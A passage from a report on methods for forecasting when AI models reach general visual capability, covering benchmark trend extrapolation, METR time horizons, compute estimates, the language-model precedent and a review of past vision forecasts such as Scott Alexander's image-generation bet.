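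The second threshold suits Geirhos's video generators and related image generators. The comparison should include specialists trained on the benchmark's own data, since a company would choose the best tool available. On Cityscapes, Vision Banana trails those specialists by about 14 points. If successive generators drew better but still needed thousands of new examples for each measuring task, that would be evidence against this route. Cost is a separate obstacle. A company might use a general model once to label its pictures, then train a small specialist on those labels for daily work. The capability would then have arrived without replacing the specialists, so testers should report accuracy and cost separately.

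Showing that a robot acts reliably takes many trials. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 59 independent tasks in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a robot is at least that reliable therefore needs 59 successes without a failure, or more trials if any fail. V-JEPA 2's result for the cup, 16 successes in 20 attempts, is consistent with a true success rate from about 56% to 94%.

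Du favours video generators that plan a task while a separate controller moves the robot. Evidence would count against this approach if generated plans became more accurate but robots still failed as often, because something other than prediction would then be limiting them. So would a general model such as GPT-6 Astra passing first without generating video, which Astra's results in simulation make a real possibility. Repeated failure on tasks that depend on a small visual detail, such as choosing the glass without a crack, would be a warning sign for JEPA.

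The last threshold is Asano's, and testing it requires a careful control. A tester could show a system a week of video from one home, ask where the scissors usually are and what has changed since Monday, then rerun the system's old benchmarks to check for forgetting. Du describes two mechanisms that move in this direction, which he calls preliminary. One system improves a robot's video planner using recordings of the robot's own attempts, and another uses failed predictions to decide which data to collect next.

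The control would be a model with fixed parameters that can search a written and visual record of the same week. If it did as well as the system that kept learning, Asano's requirement would look unnecessary for this kind of task. A fairer test of his view would therefore include a skill that is hard to look up, such as recognising by sight when this family's bread dough has risen enough.

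## Which methods can forecast the arrival, and how far can they be trusted?

No current method can date the arrival of general visual capability to within a year. Extending the trend on one benchmark gives dates from October 2026 to January 2030, depending on the human score chosen as the target. An estimate based on computing power gives 2029 to 2032, and the history of language models suggests late 2027. Working out these dates is still useful because it shows which assumptions affect them most.

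### Extending a benchmark trend

This method needs at least two dated scores obtained under the same conditions, and a human score on the same test. A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert each score s, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The rise from 90% to 99% therefore counts for slightly more than the rise from 50% to 90%, which fits the common experience that the final errors are the hardest to remove.

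On BabyVision, the best published score from the picture alone rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to 65.7% in August. In log-odds, it rose from −0.01 to 0.65, or about 0.095 a month. The adults tested by Chen and colleagues scored 94.1%, or 2.77 in log-odds, which is 2.12 above the August score. At 0.095 a month, models would reach the adult level about 22 months after August, in June 2028.

The date depends heavily on whom the models have to match:

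| Target on BabyVision | Log-odds | Date on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, a rough guess for six-year-olds | 0.85 | October 2026 |
| 90%, if the adults tested were better than average | 2.20 | December 2027 |
| 94.1%, the adults tested | 2.77 | June 2028 |
| 99%, nearly perfect | 4.60 | January 2030 |

The figure for six-year-olds comes from adding their lead of about 20 points on a short test to Gemini 3 Pro's score on the full set. It could easily be wrong by ten points. The 90% target is also a guess, but it is reasonable because all 16 adults had a university degree.

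Other choices affect the forecast date almost as much. A straight line through the raw percentages reaches the adult score in August 2027, ten months earlier than the log-odds line, and passes 100% three months after that. Dating the first score to Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, instead of to the score's publication in January, moves the log-odds date to the end of 2028.

One more score can also shift the line. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% on BabyVision in June 2026. The model's developer, Moonshot AI, reported that score itself, and it belongs on this line only if the model did not use Python. In that case, a line from January to June would reach the adult level in mid-2027. With so few points, a forecaster cannot tell a change in the trend from ordinary differences between developers.

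For models that can use Python, the best score in July 2026 was 90.5%, 0.52 below the adults in log-odds. There is no comparable score from January, so their rate of improvement is unknown. If it were the same as for models given only the picture, they would match the adults in December 2026.

Other visual tests give different dates. On SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, a line through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 reaches the human score in December 2026. On the test of whether an object is visible, the newer model did no better than the older one, so the line never reaches a higher target. Averaging these dates would give too early a forecast, because a general capability must include the skills that improve slowly. This method is best used to forecast each skill separately and track the one that is furthest behind.

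### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed 50% of the time. This length, called the model's 50% time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can handle, not how long it can work on its own.

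The underlying curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks have an average β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A 50% success rate does not mean that every task is a coin toss. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

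The tracker covers only software tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer from screenshots. Most of these benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR often had to assume that β was 0.6 and calculate the horizon from that score. Horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on screen tasks, and the gap was about 50 times in March 2025. The screen horizons were growing at a similar rate, so METR put them about two years behind.

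The lag follows from the size of the gap and the doubling time:

lag = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. Closing it would take about 23 months at one doubling every four months, the approximate rate for software since 2024. METR (2026) found a longer doubling time, 196 days, when it combined its newer measurements with older ones going back to 2019.

| Gap | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
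|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 21 months | 34 months |
| 50 times | 23 months | 36 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 43 months |

If the four-month rate held, agents would reach a horizon of about 100 minutes on screen tasks in early 2027. Software models had reached that level by March 2025.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) allows a rough check of the trend. It tested agents on 108 longer jobs, such as filing an expense claim, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. If every job is treated as 1.6 hours long, METR's curve puts the model's horizon at about 20 minutes. The model also completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which implies a horizon of about 13 minutes if the median task takes about two minutes, as in the original version. A horizon of two minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would reach 27 minutes by June 2026, so the trend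 held up fairly well over those 15 months.

The success rates within the new benchmark fit the curve less well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, whereas the curve and their overall scores predict a success rate of about a third on 30-minute jobs. They completed none of the longest jobs. Even among the jobs that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy.

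*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use. Part of the reason is that short visual tasks can be hard for an agent in ways unrelated to their length. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up that drifts across the screen, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

Length is an even worse guide to difficulty in video. METR notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although it was far from mastering video. METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark and found no clear relationship between its accuracy and the length of the relevant part of the video. A question about a long video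 may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip to them.

The lag on screen tasks also reflects more than vision, because models were about equally far behind on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure as text. Progress can be much slower in other visual domains. Tesla's driving software, measured by a different method, took about 20 months to double its horizon. At that rate, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years.

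Forecasters can at least show how uncertain their forecasts are. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI and the software business, fits a line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and extends it to estimate when they will reach a working day, week, month and year. It repeats the fit 10,000 times with different random selections of models and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. It also fits the line to older models alone and compares the predictions with later models' horizons. But the range reflects only uncertainty about which models are in the sample, not the possibility that METR's tasks are unrepresentative. The study itself describes the result as an extrapolation.

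*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, is more sceptical because researchers still dispute whether tasks given to models of different generations are comparable, and whether the time people take on a benchmark is informative about messier work. For vision, the second objection is more serious. METR's method suits forecasts of office work on a screen, but it needs a measure of difficulty other than time before it can forecast when general visual capability will arrive. METR lists visual puzzles such as ZeroBench and ARC-AGI only as a possible future experiment, and warns that some of them were designed to be harder for AI than for people.

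### How much computation might vision need?

A forecaster can also estimate how much training the capability requires and when developers will be able to afford it. Zhuang Liu gives the only numerical estimate in the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues. Liu estimates that the capability requires 1,000 to 10,000 times the effective compute of language pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Liu argues that vision requires more because it has no ready-made units like words, so a model must form its own abstractions.

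If the available computation grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to grow by a factor F is

years = ln F / ln g

The table assumes that computation for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. The second row adds a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, for a combined growth of fifteenfold a year. The dates are counted from August 2026, when the white paper appeared.

| Assumption | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
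|---|---|---|
| More computation only | 4.3 years (late 2030) | 5.7 years (spring 2032) |
| More computation and better algorithms | 2.6 years (early 2029) | 3.4 years (around the end of 2029) |
| As above, but vision gets a tenth of the computation | 3.4 years (around the end of 2029) | 4.3 years (late 2030) |

The most doubtful assumption in the first two rows is that vision gets the whole budget. A developer would have to devote its largest training run entirely to images and video, even though its customers mostly pay for writing, coding and office work. The third row gives vision a tenth of the budget, which is more realistic but also a guess. At fifteenfold annual growth, holding vision's share constant at a tenth delays the date by only about ten months.

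The calculation also assumes that growth continues at the same pace for years and that better algorithms for language help equally with video. The second assumption is uncertain because many of those improvements may work only for text. If they don't transfer to video, the first row is the better guide.

The forecast dates depend on the starting point as well as the growth rate. Liu does not specify which language model he is comparing vision with. If he means the largest training runs of 2026, the dates in the table apply. If he means GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, six years of fivefold annual growth have already multiplied the available computation by more than 15,000. In that case, developers already have enough computation for the training but have not used it on vision.

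Liu presents some of his views as speculative, and his estimate applies only to "some settings". Other contributors give reasons to think less scale may be needed. Deva Ramanan argues that variety matters more than quantity in training data, so carefully chosen data could greatly reduce the scale required. David Fouhey observes that many visual problems need surprisingly little data to reach reasonable performance. Neither gives a number, and nobody has measured how much computation would produce the abstractions Liu has in mind. His estimate is therefore most useful as a reason not to assume that general capabilities will emerge in vision with the same amount of computation as in language.

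### The precedent of language models

Robert Geirhos expects video models to develop as language models did, from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to ChatGPT. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, 30 months later. Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025. If Veo 3 was the "GPT-3 moment" for vision, the same interval would put a visual equivalent of ChatGPT in November 2027.

The analogy has some basis. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that both kinds of model are large and learn to generate data from the web, and that this gives them a similar range of abilities they weren't trained for. Progress was also fast at the time, since Google announced Veo 3 only five months after Veo 2.

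But the choice of matching events is arbitrary. Counting from Veo 3's release in July 2025 moves the date to January 2028. Veo 3 may also be closer to GPT-2, which could do many tasks badly. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, 45 months before ChatGPT. Counting 45 months from Veo 3's announcement in May 2025 gives February 2029.

We also can't estimate from one precedent how much such intervals vary. If the true interval could be half or twice as long, the forecast ranges from August 2026 to May 2030. Language is also a biased example, since people remember it as a precedent because it succeeded quickly. Self-driving cars, which rely on machine vision and have drawn heavy investment, have progressed more slowly and would suggest a much later date.

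The end point is also unclear. ChatGPT made language models popular partly because OpenAI had trained its model to follow instructions and had built a simple way to use it, but it still made many mistakes. A visual ChatGPT might therefore be widely used but unreliable at many visual tasks, and it could appear years before a model that matches people on unfamiliar puzzles. The precedent is better evidence that rapid change is possible than that it will happen in any particular month.

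### Early signals from smaller models

Developers often train several small models before paying for a large one. They fit a curve called a scaling law, commonly of the form

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the model's prediction error, C is the training computation, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the small models. The method can be applied to image and video models too. It predicts how much better a larger model will be at its training task, and a forecaster can convert that amount of computation into a date.

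It is hard to forecast a model's abilities from its prediction error. A video generator can reduce its error by drawing grass and water more accurately without getting better at solving mazes. Du and colleagues' work on language models suggests that some abilities appear only once the error falls below a certain level, but nobody has established such a level for general visual capability.

Predicting test scores directly from model size avoids this step but can fail badly. In the older Qwen3-VL family, the largest model has 29 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter version but scored only 0.64 higher in log-odds on BabyVision. If that trend continued, a model would have to be nearly two billion times larger than the biggest one to match the adult score. This extrapolation ignores changes in training, which probably explain why the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B later scored far higher.

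Fine-tuning can also help forecast when an ability will arrive. If a small model fails at a task but succeeds after a little fine-tuning, a stronger model may soon succeed without any. To estimate when, a forecaster would fine-tune a series of models on increasing numbers of examples, measure how much earlier the ability appears with each number, and extrapolate to zero examples.

Jadon and colleagues' results show how this might work and how it can go wrong. Tuning raised their 4-billion-parameter image generator's score for outlining described objects from 24.1 to 67.9. In log-odds, that gain equals 20 months of progress at the recent rate on BabyVision. A forecaster using these figures would have expected an untuned model to reach 67.9 20 months later, but the much stronger Nano Banana Pro had already done so. This is only an illustration, because the rate came from a different test and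 the small model was far behind the best ones. But it shows that a forecaster would need to tune the leading models, which most outsiders cannot do.

The amount of fine-tuning is another problem, because results from training on the scale that Jadon and colleagues used are weak evidence of what larger models will do without fine-tuning. Training on only a few hundred examples would give clearer evidence, and the prediction would be more convincing if models of several sizes showed the same pattern.

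### Expert panels and prediction markets

Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence include visual conditions, but usually alongside non-visual ones. Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, are examples.

The question on "weakly general" AI has four conditions, two of which require vision. The system must take a school mathematics exam from images of the pages, and it must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in less than 100 hours of play. The other two conditions are a conversation test and a language test. The question on the first general AI system is more demanding. The system must hold a two-hour conversation that can include pictures and sound, use suitable robot hardware to assemble a detailed model car, and pass tests of knowledge and programming.

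A date from either question is the date by which a single system meets all the conditions, so it isn't a forecast for vision alone. Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance that a system will meet four conditions by a certain year. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each has an 84% chance, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. The median date for the visual conditions alone would then be earlier, perhaps by years. If one condition is much harder than the rest, the date depends mostly on that condition. For the second question, that could be the model car, which tests robotic manipulation as well as vision.

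The conditions also cover a narrow range of visual tasks. A system could read an exam page and learn one game without being able to trace a tangled line or outline objects in a photograph. So the answers to these questions are a poor substitute for a forecast of general visual capability, even when hundreds of people have contributed.

The white paper by Kataoka and colleagues is closer to a panel on the right subject, but it does not combine its contributors' views into a single forecast, which is sensible because they disagree about what they would be forecasting. In a better survey, experts would estimate when models will pass each of several defined tests, such as matching the average adult on 20 new kinds of puzzle, and how those dates would change if a leading company doubled its spending on vision. The experts could still be wrong about every date, but their disagreements would be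 easier to interpret.

### Difficulties that affect every method

All of these methods assume that developers will keep working on vision at roughly the present rate, but a decision by one company can break a trend. Alibaba's BabyVision score rose as much between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B as the best scores had been rising every 16 months or so. Claude's scores fell slightly from one version to the next.

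If the rate of progress on BabyVision doubled in January 2027, models working from the picture alone would reach the adult level in September 2027 instead of June 2028; if it halved, they would reach it in November 2029. Both changes are plausible, since a company that starts selling robots might invest heavily in vision, while another might drop an expensive video product, as OpenAI did with Sora. Besides scores, forecasters should therefore follow hiring, product plans and the share of computing power that goes to vision, though companies seldom publish that share.

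In METR's comparison, OSWorld was the only screen benchmark with a short horizon and image input, so METR could not tell whether domains where models are weak tend to catch up or stagnate. Extra investment makes catching up more likely, because a neglected skill often has easy improvements left. But if developers neglect a skill because nobody will pay for it, it can stay weak for years.

It is hard to interpret a rising score when a model's training data are secret. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training puzzles by the same procedure as BabyVision to study the effects of training. A developer could do the same on a larger scale without announcing it, and the trend line would look the same as if its model had improved at vision in general. METR notes that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on with reinforcement learning. Models may therefore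 improve faster on benchmarks than on the work they represent.

Benchmarks also saturate. People completed 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the revised version and the best agent at 90.2%. A forecaster who had chosen the human score as the threshold for arrival would have had to declare it met, even though Claude Opus 4.8, which scored similarly on the revised version, failed almost four-fifths of the longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0. METR's software tasks have the same problem, and since May 2026 METR has warned that they can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

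Moving to a harder benchmark interrupts the series of scores used for a forecast, and the new benchmark may have more than one score. OSWorld 2.0, for example, has a strict score and a partial score. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark data, charts the strict score. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, lists Astra's figure as a partial score on a subset of the tasks.

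The choice between strict and partial scores affects any forecast based on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the strict measure and 54.8% on the partial one. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, but the comparison is only approximate because Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The two scores rose by almost the same amount in log-odds, but reaching 90% would take two and a half more gains of that size on the strict measure and less than one on the partial measure.

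Forecasters could reduce several of these problems by designing a test for forecasting. They would use private puzzles of many kinds, add new kinds every year, and test each leading model on its release day, with and without Python. If they kept access to older models, they could run those on the new puzzles too, so that changing the test did not break the trend. Two years of quarterly results would give eight points on each trend line, enough to show whether progress is steady and whether it speeds up when a developer invests.

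## How have earlier forecasts about machine vision turned out?

Very few forecasts about machine vision have had both written terms and a known outcome. Some of these expected too much progress and others too little, and several outcomes depended on how a judge interpreted a few words. The best documented is a bet about image generators that ran from 2022 to 2025.

### A three-year bet on image generators

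In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things named in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox with lipstick on, the model might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these problems. A reader called Vitor replied that the problems came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might require solving AI as a whole. The two bet $100 on what the best generator would be able to do on 1 June 2025.

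The terms, which Alexander sets out in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, named five pictures:

- a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth (stained glass)
- a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting)
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail (digital art)
- an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms (3D render)
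- a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball (pixel art)

The generator would have ten attempts at each prompt, and a prompt would count as solved if at least one picture was correct in every detail. Alexander needed three of the five prompts solved to win. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Under this rule, a picture had to get the details right, but a generator could win without doing so reliably. Suppose each picture has a 6.7% chance (1 in 15) of being right. The chance that at least one of ten is right is then 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, and a model that solves each prompt with probability 50% wins the bet half the time.

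After three months, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He reports that people at Google helped him run the prompts through Imagen, the company's image generator. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so by his scoring, a model that could win the bet probably existed before he made it.

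Many readers disagreed, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The raters split five to five on the llama, because the supposed bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the tail. None accepted the basketball picture, because the robot did not look like a farmer or seem to be inside a cathedral, and the ball looked more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

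Surge AI also had 20 raters compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 side by side. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. Alexander, who counted only fully correct pictures, had given Imagen three points and DALL-E 2 none. Counting this way can make two generators look further apart than they are.

Judges disagreed again in December 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Google's newer generator with getting four prompts right after only four attempts at each. Alexander credited it with three, based on pictures from about the same time.

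| Date of the pictures | Generator | Judge | Prompts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Forum user | 4 of 5 |
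| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 |

The January 2024 ruling also settled a separate public forecast. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) attracted 85 forecasters, who put the chance of a win that year at 90%. Users of prediction markets gave 62%, according to Alexander. Both groups thought a win more likely than not, but DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short. It drew the cat and the farmer correctly, but the llama still had no bell on its tail, the raven had no key and the astronaut was not quite holding the fox. The 90% forecast may still have been reasonable, since one in ten such forecasts should fail, but people placed a lot of confidence in a result that depended on a judge's view of small details.

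Alexander's win with GPT-4o in 2025 was much clearer. A reader generated the pictures on 1 June, and all five prompts worked on the first try. Five successes in a row would have had at most a 5% chance if GPT-4o got fewer than about 55% of such pictures right. Gwern was a little generous in calling the ball red, which he did because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander only needed three of the prompts to work.

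GPT-4o still failed when Alexander combined several of the elements in one picture. He asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specific headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compares the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admits he can't prove this. He expects models to overcome the problem by drawing part of a picture, checking the prompt and continuing.

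### Can a developer train for a famous prompt?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus argues that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have made extra training examples to fix the known failures. Success on those prompts would then be weak evidence that the model could handle prompts nobody had discussed.

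Marcus supports this with new failures. GPT-4o made mistakes in all four attempts to draw a row of characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. In an earlier post, *Image generation*, he reports that Google's Imagen 4 failed four times out of four to draw a horse riding an astronaut. It also drew watches badly unless they showed ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements.

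Marcus is right that the bet cannot establish a general ability. But his own tests give some reason to doubt that GPT-4o had only learned the famous prompts. It correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and that prompt was much like those in the bet but probably new. The prompts it failed were harder in a different way, because several of them required an abnormal number of limbs, heads or wheels. A fairer test, which neither Marcus nor Alexander reports, would use many unpublished prompts with the same number of objects and relations as the original five.

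Later models have solved at least one of Marcus's examples. In April, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. But this is a single picture, and people had been discussing the horse and the astronaut since 2022, so Marcus could raise the same objection. His forecast that easy counterexamples will remain at the end of 2027 cannot be checked until then.

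### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

Two of the four benchmarks were visual. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what a person is doing with an object in a short video. The other measures how often a model still correctly names the object in a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection after someone has altered the pixels to mislead it. The remaining two were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams. The table gives the forecasts and results for the first year, with errors in the last column expressed in log-odds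 so that those near the middle and the ends of the scale are comparable.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| MMLU (exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |

The forecasts for vision were much better than those for text and mathematics. Both visual results fell within the forecasters' 90% ranges, while the text and mathematics results fell outside them. In log-odds, the error on MATH was 16 times the error on video recognition. Forecasters overestimated progress only on robustness to altered photographs, and Steinhardt found it worrying that this safety-related property had improved more slowly than general ability.

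The vision forecasts may have been good because scores on both visual tests kept moving slowly, rather than because the forecasters were better at judging vision. On MATH, Google's language model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50% in one step. Google published the result on the day of the deadline, and the forecasters would have looked far more accurate if it had come out a day later. Neither visual test had a comparable jump that year.

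Low prizes are also unlikely to explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate prediction of the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's prediction for 2026.

Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares several sets of predictions for mathematics and exams. His own forecasts did well: the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus forecasts were about as good, but the Hypermind forecasts were far off on MMLU again. The review does not score the visual questions, so the comparison between vision and text is based on a single year.

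Both visual benchmarks also mostly measured models trained for those tasks. Accurate forecasts of such scores are weak evidence about whether anyone could have predicted that Veo 3, which Google trained to make videos, would solve mazes.

### Computer use in 2025

A newer survey included a task closer to general visual capability. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of how well AI models would do by the end of the year, including on OSWorld, the benchmark in which a model operates a computer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results. Most of the 421 participants were early in their AI careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

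| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0%, or 71.7% with OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Even this optimistic group underestimated progress on OSWorld. The median forecast was a gain of 1.53 in log-odds, which was 73% of the actual gain of 2.10. The error was smaller than on Cybench and about as large as on SWE-bench Verified, where the group overestimated progress. Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, so mathematics is not always harder to forecast than tasks involving vision.

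Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% on OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast error from 6 points to nearly 13. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On OSWorld, 86% of the ranges contained it, which suggests that people were suitably uncertain. However, that figure may be based on the uncorrected score, in which case the true share is probably lower.

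The participants' explanations suggest that some of them misjudged what the test required. Those with low forecasts tended to think that OSWorld depended on combining vision with language, which models did poorly. Those with high forecasts thought it was an engineering problem that enough time and effort would solve. The high forecasts were closer, but not necessarily because models learned to see better. Epoch AI points out that an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, which few forecasters seem to have known at the time.

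The benchmark also changed during the year, so the participants were forecasting a score on a test that was not yet final. A revision in July altered most of the tasks, and the benchmark's maintainers kept editing the instructions afterwards. About a tenth of the tasks also use live data from the web.

### A puzzle for schoolchildren

In 2024, a forum user tried GPT-4o on a puzzle for children in grades 3 and 4 from the Mathematical Kangaroo, an international competition. A page with holes turns over onto small pictures, and the child has to say which ones show through. Turning the page reverses left and right, so a hole further to the left reveals a picture further to the right. GPT-4o identified the pictures correctly but did not account for the reversal.

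The user then wrote a program to generate similar puzzles. GPT-4o solved six of 50 (12%), compared with 4% for random guessing. Guessing would produce six or more correct answers only about 1.4% of the time, so GPT-4o probably had a slight ability to solve them. The user predicted that heavy fine-tuning would take it above 60%, and that a general-purpose model would pass 95% "soon". The user left open only whether this would happen before or after an AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

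There is no clear answer. OpenAI's o1 later solved an easier puzzle from the same discussion, finding the numbers above yellow squares, but still failed the original. Nobody appears to have published a newer model's score on the 50 generated puzzles. The Olympiad gold came in 2025, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI. Six months later, the best model still correctly answered only two-thirds of BabyVision's questions about how an object looks from another side. This suggests that the gold came first, but the BabyVision questions are different puzzles, and "soon" sets no deadline to check.

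Planned Obsolescence made predictions for 2026 in January and reviewed them on 13 August. The forecast that came closest to being both about vision and resolved gave about an 80% chance that a model would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game of comparable difficulty. The author considers it fulfilled because Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. However, the game also requires planning and memory, and the comparison with a child is the author's estimate. The author thought progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, while two forecasts about generated films were still open and roughly on track.

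### What can forecasters learn from this?

The sample is too small to show that forecasts about vision usually err in one direction. The bet and the Metaculus question both concern the same five prompts, and Steinhardt's two visual results come from one group of forecasters in one year. OSWorld and Pokémon also test skills other than vision. Forecasters underestimated progress in computer use and, slightly, in video recognition, but overestimated progress in robustness. Alexander correctly predicted that image generators would meet the bet's terms within three years, but he was wrong to claim that they had done so after three months. Vitor, who doubted that ordinary progress would be enough, lost on the agreed terms.

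These cases also don't show that picture quality is easier to forecast than reasoning or robustness, because none of the forecasts was about quality alone. As with generated videos, though, better-looking pictures were not always correct. DALL-E 3 produced clearly more attractive pictures than those from 2022, but it still solved only two of the five prompts.

There is stronger evidence that wording and judging matter. A generator first solved three of Alexander's prompts in September 2022, December 2024 or June 2025, depending on whose count is used. A forecaster can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the judge, asking that person to rule on a few borderline examples, and fixing the benchmark version before the forecast begins. Keeping the test prompts secret until the deadline would also answer Marcus's objection.

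The choice of target probably affects the forecast date more than errors in the expected rate of progress. If the BabyVision trend line underestimates progress by as much as the AI Digest forecasters did on OSWorld, models working from the picture alone would match the adults in December 2027 instead of June 2028. Choosing a different human score as the target moved the date by more than three years.
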